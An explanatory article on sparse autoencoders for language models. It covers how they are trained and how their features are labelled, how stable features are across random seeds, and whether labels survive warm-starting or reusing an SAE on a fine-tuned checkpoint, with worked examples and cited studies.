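# Warm-starting sparse autoencoders from earlier checkpoints: cost, feature drift and the validity of old labels

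## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its labels depend on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few features, drawn from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train an SAE on one version of a model, give its features short labels, and use the labelled features to build monitors, edits and explanations. But developers keep training the model, and each round of training changes the activity the labels are based on. One response is a warm start, in which researchers initialize a new SAE with the old one's weights and train it briefly on the updated model. Whether the old labels still apply depends on what a feature consists of and how it was labelled.

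### Activations and checkpoints

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token from the vectors that reach it and adds the update to that token's vector. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of that total for one token after one chosen layer. An activation has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the small open models on which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues first tried the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

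The model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. A fine-tuned version, which has had extra training on a narrower set of examples, is also a checkpoint. Two checkpoints generally produce different activations for the same sentence.

A single entry of an activation vector rarely means anything on its own. One explanation is superposition, in which the model has more concepts to represent than the vector has entries, so it uses overlapping directions in activation space instead of one entry per concept. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

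### From an activation to features and back

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries and let $M$ be the number of features, usually far larger than $n$. The encoder computes one coefficient per feature, and the decoder adds the features up again:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder row of feature $i$. Together with a bias it determines when the feature fires, that is, when its coefficient rises above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the loss

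$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients. The second term, the L1 penalty, pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers usually hold the decoder vectors at length 1, since otherwise smaller coefficients and longer vectors would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly used one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder, so a feature's encoder row and decoder vector pointed the same way. Later SAEs generally learn the two separately. The direction that activates a feature can then differ from the direction it adds to the reconstruction, which causes much of the trouble with old labels.

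The L1 penalty also shrinks coefficients that should be large, and newer designs replace it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) brought the TopK SAE to language models. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, with an average of $k$ per token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero.

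A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take the activation $x = (4, 4)$, three features and a decoder bias of zero.

| Feature | Encoder row | Bias | Value before ReLU | Coefficient | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | −1 | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −4 + 4 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1.1 | 2.4 + 3.2 − 1.1 = 4.5 | 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

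The code is (1, 0, 4.5), and the reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.7, 3.6). This differs from the activation by (0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.55, for a loss of 0.80. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ or a JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 2 would keep only feature 3. The code would be sparser, but the reconstruction would be (2.7, 3.6), with a squared error of 1.85.

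### How a feature gets its label

Features are labelled after training, by looking at the text on which they fire, because the loss doesn't measure meaning. Cunningham and colleagues ran 50,000 short passages through the model, rescaled each feature's coefficients to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and took the 20 passages with the highest values. They showed five of these to GPT-4 and used its description of when the feature fires as the label. A second language model then used the label to predict the coefficients on other passages, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values.

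The procedure has since become cheap enough to cover whole dictionaries. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed an open model 40 examples per feature, at a cost of about $200 per million features. They scored each label by testing whether another model, given only the label, could tell passages on which the feature fires from passages on which it does not. They also found that the label depends on which examples are chosen. Using only the examples on which the feature fires most strongly tends to produce a specific label that misses much of the weaker firing, while using examples from the full range of firing strengths can produce a label too vague to use.

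A label therefore summarises when one feature of one SAE fired on one sample of text in one checkpoint. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, specifies what each label describes by model, SAE and feature index. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that labels from the standard pipeline are in principle independent of the feature's effect on the model's behaviour.

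Many labels are also poor from the start. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label is third-person singular verbs but which fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Even a feature whose label scores well can fail to fire on similar text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu had a language model write new passages closely resembling those on which a feature fires, and checked whether the feature fired on the new ones too. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A label that fails on a new checkpoint may have failed on the old one too, so its performance there is the first thing to check.

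### What people build on labelled features

The simplest product is a monitor, which raises a flag when a feature's coefficient passes a threshold. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses labelled features to detect machine-written text, so that a person can check the basis for a verdict. A monitor depends on the encoder row, the bias and the scale of the coefficients, but not on the decoder vector.

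Steering changes what the model writes by adding a feature's decoder vector to the activation or holding the feature's coefficient at a chosen value. In the best-known case, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural value, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. *LangFIR* (2026) uses features to control which language a model answers in.

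An ablation removes a feature's contribution, its coefficient times its decoder vector, as the model runs. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) examines ablation-style edits meant to keep a model from revealing personal data, where a wrong label could leave the data exposed. To draw a circuit diagram, researchers ablate features in an earlier layer one at a time, record how much the coefficient of a chosen later feature falls, and add an arrow for each large effect. The diagram depends on every feature in it and on the links between them, so it can go out of date in more ways than a single monitor can.

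### Index, decoder vector and firing pattern

Three properties of a feature can change separately. Its index is the number under which the SAE stores it. Its decoder vector is the direction it adds to the SAE's reconstruction. Its firing pattern, which is what a label describes, is the list of its coefficients over a fixed set of tokens.

If features 1 and 3 of the toy SAE swap encoder rows, biases and decoder vectors, the reconstruction is still (3.7, 3.6), but their two labels are now attached to the wrong feature numbers. If they swap only encoder rows and biases, each feature number keeps its decoder vector, but the two coefficients are exchanged. The reconstruction then becomes 4.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 0.8), far from the activation.

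Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran both swaps at full scale on SAEs for vision models. Li ablated a feature in the original SAE and its counterpart in the altered copy, then compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the original feature. All 640 pairs passed in copies with renumbered features, once a matching procedure had recovered the new numbers, but none passed in copies with shuffled encoder rows and untouched decoder vectors.

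The same work gives a formula for how far two features differ in what they add at the layer itself:

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular). $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two firing patterns, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The result is zero only if all three equal 1. Two features with identical decoder vectors and equal strength, but with $\rho = 0.8$, differ by 0.4, well over the 0.25 limit Li used to predict a pass.

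Li's renumbered copies also had rescaled features, with the encoder side multiplied by some factor and the decoder vector divided by it. Such rescaling leaves the effect of ablation exactly the same, but it would make a monitor with a fixed threshold flag too much or too little.

### Measures of quality, and why they say little about labels

Researchers judge an SAE mainly by sparsity and fidelity. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of features active on a token; in the toy example, two features fire. Unexplained variance measures fidelity as the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so a perfect SAE scores 0 and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 1. The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had an L0 below 300 and left at most 35% of the variance unexplained. In the largest, which had 34 million features, about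 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired across ten million tokens.

A more demanding check splices the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and measures how much worse the model then predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the standard collection of SAE tests, express this as the share of loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

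$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. The score makes reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, but with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

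None of these numbers measures whether a label is still true, because they are all totals over the whole dictionary. Randomly renumbering the features would leave L0, unexplained variance and spliced loss unchanged but make nearly every label false. The features themselves can also differ with little effect on the totals. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features had a strict counterpart in the reference, with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the share was still only 29%.

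One of their examples, from another SAE design, shows that features with the same number in two SAEs can have very different labels. The matching procedure paired feature 2,782 of the small-budget SAE with feature 2,782 of the reference, probably because both runs began from the same random weights. One was labeled as the word "average" and the statistical expressions around it, and the other as mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Their encoder and decoder cosines averaged below 0.2. Another pair with a shared number averaged above 0.8, and its two labels were nearly the same.

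Decoder cosine at least compares individual features, and a low value is a good reason to doubt an old label. A high value is weaker evidence that the label still holds, since Li's shuffled copies had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 throughout. The usual cut-off of 0.7 is also lenient, as it accepts vectors up to about 46 degrees apart.

SAEBench's interpretability score doesn't test whether old labels still fit after retraining. It has a language model write a new label for each sampled feature and then tests that label, so a high score means only that the retrained features can be described. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that the true features of a language model are unknown. Researchers can therefore score an SAE against the truth only on artificial data with known features, and the test set used there scores the match in direction and the match in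 firing separately.

### The choice a new checkpoint forces

If a labelled SAE is left unchanged when a new model checkpoint arrives, each feature keeps its index and decoder vector, but the encoder receives different activations, so firing patterns can shift. The shift may be uneven. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of features.

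Training a new SAE from scratch fits the dictionary to the new activations but requires a full training run. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens. Training from scratch also assigns new feature numbers, and SAEs that start from different random weights learn partly different features even on the same activations.

A warm start takes much less compute than a fresh run and keeps the feature numbering, but reusing all the old labels unchecked is risky because the usual loss has no term for keeping features close to their earlier versions. Feature 4,217, for example, will keep its number, but training on the new activations can change its encoder row and decoder vector.

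## What training a new dictionary from scratch does to feature identities

A team that trains a new SAE from scratch on a new checkpoint can't expect feature 4,217 to match its old label. Renumbering the features doesn't change the reconstruction, so the loss doesn't favour the old numbers. Each feature's number depends on the random initial weights, which depend on the random seed.

Reusing the old seed preserves some of the feature numbering. Paulo and Belrose (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind told them every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers. But feature 2,782 has two dissimilar labels in the SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues, which suggests that a shared seed does little to guarantee that a feature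 number keeps its meaning.

Training a new dictionary from a different random seed renumbers the features, which would be easy to undo on its own. It also changes some of the features themselves, which is a harder problem because some old labels then have no matching feature in the new dictionary.

### Matching features after the fact

To carry labels over to a fresh SAE, researchers match each old feature to a new one by comparing vectors. The simplest rule picks the new feature whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to the old feature's, but this can match two old features to the same new one. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing of old and new features with the highest total cosine similarity.

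Suppose old feature 1 has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with new features A and B, and old feature 2 has cosines of 0.85 and 0.3 with them. The best-cosine rule matches both old features to A. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, even though A is the nearest neighbour of feature 1, because the cosines then total 1.65, compared with 1.2 for the other one-to-one pairing.

One-to-one assignment is slow because its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in an early blog post on this work that matching two SAEs of 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. The faster rule gives almost the same answer. Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same share of matched features with both rules, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that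 the two rules' sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

The choice of vectors to compare matters more. Paulo and Belrose match features twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings pick the same counterpart and both cosines exceed 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count beside a looser one, the share of features whose best decoder cosine exceeds 0.7. The strict count can be very low even when the two dictionaries are clearly related. In the 5-million-token SAE of Ghosh and colleagues, only 2% of features met the strict criterion, but the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a counterpart for 67%.

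Comparing decoder vectors can also fail to show whether two features fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that decoder similarity and firing similarity can vary independently even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion and have perpendicular decoder vectors.

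This can happen through splitting, where several features in the new SAE divide up the firing of one old feature. If $n$ new features take equal shares of its squared coefficients, each has a firing cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the old feature, or 0.71 for two and 0.5 for four. A one-to-one matching pairs the old feature with one of the parts and makes the others look new. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport. They give each feature a weight proportional to its average squared coefficient, then compute a way to move the weight of one dictionary onto the other that favors moves between similar features. An old feature's weight can then be split between two new features, and its label may need to cover both.

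When a label supports an edit to the model, Li recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass the ablation test and how many have a high decoder cosine. Li does not settle whether a feature that passes the test also keeps its label.

### How much agreement chance produces

A feature always has a best match in another dictionary, even an unrelated one, so the cosine of that match should be compared with a baseline. One baseline is the cosine between a decoder vector of length 1 and a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions. If the decoder vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the random vector. That entry averages 0 by symmetry. The squares of all $d$ entries add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is about 0.036 for GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI whose activations have 768 entries.

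For large $d$ the cosine is close to normally distributed, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ random vectors, about $F e^{-dt^2/2}$ will exceed $t$. The best of them lies near the value of $t$ at which this expected number is 1:

$$F\,e^{-d t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

With $F = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, this gives $\sqrt{19.4/768} \approx 0.16$. The estimate is slightly high because the exponential overstates the tail, and the true average is nearer 0.14. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the level more precisely from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines, and its result agrees with measured baselines to within 0.03% for activations with 128 to 1,024 entries.

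The usual threshold of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero. Two random dictionaries of this size form 268 million pairs of vectors, and the formula predicts that fewer than $10^{-70}$ of those pairs would exceed the threshold. Passing 0.7 therefore rules out chance, but it is still a lenient test of whether two features are the same.

Chance matters much more for averages. In the smallest model Liu studied, whose activations have 128 entries, random dictionaries produce an average best cosine of roughly 0.3, which could be mistaken for partial agreement.

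After a warm start, old and new vectors can be compared at the same index, without searching for a match. Each feature starts at a cosine of 1 with its old vector, so a fairer baseline than random directions is how far retraining alone would move it, which a null step measures. Cosines between random directions average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.036, so even a feature whose cosine had fallen to 0.16 would be more than four standard deviations above chance.

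The calculation also assumes that directions spread evenly around the origin, which can be far from true. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160M and found that the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average to 0.002. Decoder vectors that stay close to the mean activation will look alike for the same reason, whatever they represent.

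### Which features come back

To measure how much each feature depends on the seed, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, $k = 64$ and 1 billion training tokens. All the runs saw the same activations in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. For each feature in one anchor SAE, they computed a reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the anchor feature's.

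On average, a feature came back in about 75% of the runs, but few features were near that average. Roughly half were stable, meaning they came back in at least 95% of the runs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, meaning they came back in at most 5% of them.

The researchers tested how much the unstable features matter by removing features from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable features still raised the unexplained variance only slightly, and the model predicted the next token only a little worse when it used the reduced reconstruction, while removing the stable features did much more damage.

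Stable and unstable features also tend to have different labels. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, "substring" appears in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. GPT-5, given only the label texts and some sorted examples, told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy. A label about letters at the start of a word is therefore a sign that a fresh run may not contain the feature.

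A high label score is less informative than whether a feature recurs across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for those features could still score well, but few of the features recurred across seeds.

Unstable features share structure across seeds, so they are not simply noise. Within one SAE, their decoder vectors occupy about 59% to 65% as many effective dimensions as the full 768, compared with 80% for stable features. The main directions of that subspace, computed from one seed, also describe the unstable features of other seeds well. Each run seems to learn different individual features within roughly the same subspace.

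The researchers reproduced the effect with an artificial dictionary that had 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but recovered the features in the plane in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that an arbitrary choice of axes can produce unstable features, though not that it explains all the unstable features in real models.

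### Why the published overlaps differ

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) matched features one to one between TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and found an average decoder cosine of about 0.80. Paulo and Belrose report much less agreement. Two SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features, and two smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%.

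| Work | Activations | Features | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to any feature of another run | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, output of one feed-forward layer | 32,768 | Features with the same counterpart by encoder and decoder, both cosines above 0.7 | 42% |
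| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, output of one feed-forward layer | 131,000 | As in the row above | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |

An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that 75% of features have a match in a typical second run, so it is a share of features, like the 42% and the 30%. The average cosine of 0.80 instead measures how similar features are.

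Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues ignore the encoder, while Paulo and Belrose reject any pair whose encoder rows don't match. Both groups found that one-to-one assignment changed little, so it is not the cause.

Dictionary size is another likely cause. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as SAEs get larger, which fits the low figure for Llama, though that comparison also changed the model. But the pattern doesn't hold in every model. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features at layer 7, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M but fell from 8% to 5% in GPT-2.

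Both groups found that SAEs with more active features per token agree less, and that longer training increases agreement. Training length can't explain the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, because Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on eight times as many tokens and still found less overlap. Neither group reran the other's setup with only one factor changed, so we don't know how much each factor contributes. EleutherAI's earlier post reported 53% overlap for what appears to be the same Pythia setup that yields 42% in the paper.

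The studies also disagree about which SAE designs are more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more reproducible than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung relay a suggestion that different numbers of dead features may explain some of this disagreement. Song and colleagues also picked the settings for each design that gave the most agreement between seeds, so their 0.80 is closer to the achievable level than to the typical one.

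The studies agree more closely that rare features are the ones at risk. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, matched pairs of the rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, against 0.96 for the most frequent. When a language model rated the similarity of the two labels in a pair from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and those with cosines below 0.2 averaged about 2. A monitor for a rare behaviour would probably depend on the kind of feature that a new training run loses.

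The lost features can have good labels. Paulo and Belrose describe one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a label score of 0.87. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague label about single characters inside longer words.

Each of these comparisons keeps the model fixed. Training a fresh SAE on a new checkpoint also changes the activations it learns from, so it will probably agree even less with the old SAE. Studies that train SAEs independently on checkpoints throughout pretraining address this more directly.

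### Reconstruction settles before the features do

A fresh run must be long for its features to be reproducible, and the loss doesn't show when it has been long enough. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data). The average cosine similarity between each feature's decoder vector and its closest match in a run with a different seed kept climbing for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, about 2.4 times the chance level.

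A rise in agreement can also be misleading. When Liu restarted dead features during training, the average cosine similarity jumped to 0.89 at epoch 10 and then fell below the average for runs without restarts.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay in SAEs trained on limited compute. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in firing patterns and in effects on the model lagged further behind. The lag in firing patterns matters for labels because they describe when features fire.

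More training reduces seed dependence but doesn't eliminate it. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended their runs from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off near 8%.

These SAEs all started from random weights. A warm start begins with features from a full training run, so those features may need far less time to stabilize. However, a good loss after a short fine-tune does not show that they have stopped changing.

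Gerasimov and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to a warm start. They pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often, and tuned it on about 2 million tokens, 0.2% of a normal run. The new SAE reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one. But the tuning moved some features towards directions found in fewer of the other runs, so even a very short fine-tune can change which features a dictionary holds while improving its reconstruction.

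A decoder vector can also stay close to its starting point and score well in evaluations even if the data never selected its direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with some weights frozen at random values, and others whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour.

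### The choice a warm start inherits

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between SAEs at the end of training, from stabilization, which is convergence from different starting points. They examined archetypal SAEs, which keep each decoder vector within the range of representative data points and had a reputation for stability. In the published comparisons, all runs of this design had started from the same decoder vectors. In Brzozowski and Chung's test on Pythia-160M, two runs with the same starting vectors remained identical throughout training. With random starts, the average distance between runs (1 minus the best cosine similarity) fell only to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

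A warm-started SAE starts from the weights of an earlier SAE. If feature 4,217 has a decoder cosine of 0.95 with its old version, the old label has a good chance of still applying, but the new SAE has not rediscovered the feature independently.

A team can make the original dictionary less arbitrary before labeling anything. One way is to pool reproducible features from several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that four SAEs were enough to supply mostly features with high reappearance rates, but this requires four full training runs. *Aligned Training*, by Brzozowski and Chung (2026), describes a method that takes less compute. It forces the inner product of each feature's encoder row and decoder vector to equal 1. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs trained this way agreed more across seeds than standard ones throughout training.

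Neither training from scratch nor warm-starting produces a unique dictionary. A warm start avoids renumbering the features and keeps most of the old ones close to what their labels describe, but it also preserves chance effects of the first run's random seed. If that run had used another seed, the Supreme Court feature might never have existed, and every later SAE in the chain would have started without it.

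## Testing the old dictionary on a new checkpoint and fine-tuning it

Fine-tuning a labelled SAE can change its features, so a team should first check whether the old SAE still works on the new checkpoint. Without any training, the team can run text through the new checkpoint, pass the activations to the unchanged SAE, and compare L0, unexplained variance and spliced loss with their values on the old checkpoint. The team can then keep the SAE, fine-tune it or train a new one.

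### Running the old SAE unchanged

The three measures detect different problems. If L0 rises, some features now fire on tokens where they were silent before. If unexplained variance rises, the old features reconstruct the new activations less accurately. If spliced loss rises, what the SAE fails to reconstruct matters for the model's predictions. In a TopK SAE, L0 is fixed, so it cannot reveal a misfit.

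Both checkpoints should process the same text, because the measures also depend on the text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports fine-tuning the same public SAEs twice on an unchanged Gemma-2-2B, once on a broad collection of human and machine writing and once on academic peer reviews, with the same sparsity penalty. At layer 22, the average L0 was 74 on the first collection and 45 on the second. A team that compares the old checkpoint on web text with the new one on chat text could mistake a gap like this for a change in the model.

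Ordinary text, chat text and unusually large activations need separate error figures. The large activations are rare, but they can dominate an average. If 0.2% of tokens have activations 20 times as long as the rest, their squared length is 400 times as large, so they contribute 0.8 units of squared length for every 0.998 units from all the other tokens. An SAE that misses 20% of the ordinary activations' squared length and all of the outliers' then misses (0.2 × 0.998 + 0.8) / 1.798, or 56%, overall. A team that saw only this average might discard an SAE that works as well as before on 99.8% of tokens.

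The average length of the activations is also worth recording, because if the new activations are 20% longer, more features can pass their thresholds even though no direction has changed. Dividing the activations by 1.2 before the encoder and multiplying the reconstruction by 1.2 afterwards corrects this without changing any feature.

### How unchanged SAEs have performed

The practice goes back to a July 2024 experiment. The researchers used three pairs of models (Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B), each consisting of a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and the chat version derived from it. For each model, they trained an SAE on a middle layer of the residual stream, using text from the Pile, a large public collection. They then spliced each SAE into the other model in its pair.

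In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE gave almost the same next-token loss as the SAE trained on the chat model, though with a higher L0. The results for Qwen were similar. The researchers also tested both SAEs on the Mistral chat model's answers to about 50 instructions. Both reconstructed these answers less well than text from the Pile, but the base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE. The weakness on chat text therefore came mostly from the SAEs' training text, and a new SAE trained on the same text would have shared it.

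The base SAE clearly failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B. On the chat model's own answers, the SAE trained for that model had an L0 of 79 and raised the loss from 0.32 to 0.72. The base SAE had an L0 of 371 and raised the loss to 19.45, which is worse than the 12.73 from setting the activation to zero. Its squared error was about 46 times the variance of the activations. The researchers traced the failure to the weights, which differed far more between the base and chat versions than is usual for a fine-tuned model.

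The same tests show why the user's prompt is a poor place to measure spliced loss. Chat training usually teaches a model to predict only the replies. On the prompts, the Gemma chat model had a loss of 6.43 with no SAE, and splicing in its own SAE lowered this to 6.40. The share of loss recovered was therefore just over 100%, although the SAE's reconstruction missed about a quarter of the variance.

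These comparisons left out activations of extreme length, which each SAE reconstructed very badly when applied to the other model. They made up at most about 0.2% of tokens in every model. The cut-off for Mistral-7B was a length of 200, about three times the average. In its chat version, just over half of the outliers fell on the marker that opens a text, and nearly all the rest fell on line breaks. These outliers still matter in practice because the model uses earlier tokens to process later ones, so a bad reconstruction at the opening marker can spoil the predictions for a whole passage.

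Later tests also found that the result depends on the model and the layer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, tested SAEs trained on base models on versions fine-tuned for narrower tasks. In a Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the base model, and the SAE reconstructed them reasonably well. In a Gemma v1 2B tuned on Python code, the similarity was only 0.67 and the SAE reconstructed the activations poorly, though some individual features still behaved similarly in the two models. The Python model came from Gemma's chat version, so the poor reconstruction may partly repeat the 2024 failure.

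*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. The team trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned models, then spliced both sets into the tuned model. From layer 1 to layer 23, the two SAEs were nearly indistinguishable. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the tuned SAE did, and the gap was also large when the model was answering instructions. A team may be able to keep most of its SAEs and retrain only the last few.

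All of these tests measure reconstruction, which can hold steady while the features that produce it change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) examines the features directly. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and, at intervals, passed activations from held-out examples through an unchanged SAE with 262,000 features. One task was MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In the model trained on MultiNLI, layer 22 activations kept an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their originals, but the cosine similarity between old and new SAE codes fell to 0.74 after 400 training examples and 0.56 after 2,000. At layer 7, the similarity between codes fell only to 0.87.

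The contrast comes partly from how similarity is measured. Suppose all activations share a component that holds 90% of their squared length, and fine-tuning changes only the rest. A raw cosine of 0.96 between activations before and after fine-tuning then means a cosine of 0.6 in the part that changed, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The SAE subtracts a bias before encoding, which can remove much of the shared component, so the change makes up a larger share of what the SAE encodes.

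Chopra's figures show that nearly parallel activations are weak evidence that the same features are firing, and that an unchanged SAE's features can start to fire in new contexts after fine-tuning. The figures compare codes token by token across all features, so they do not show which features changed. They also omit reconstruction error, so the SAE may still have fitted the new activations well.

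### Keep, fine-tune or start afresh

None of these experiments supplies a numerical cut-off, so the decision rests on comparing the new figures with the old ones, layer by layer.

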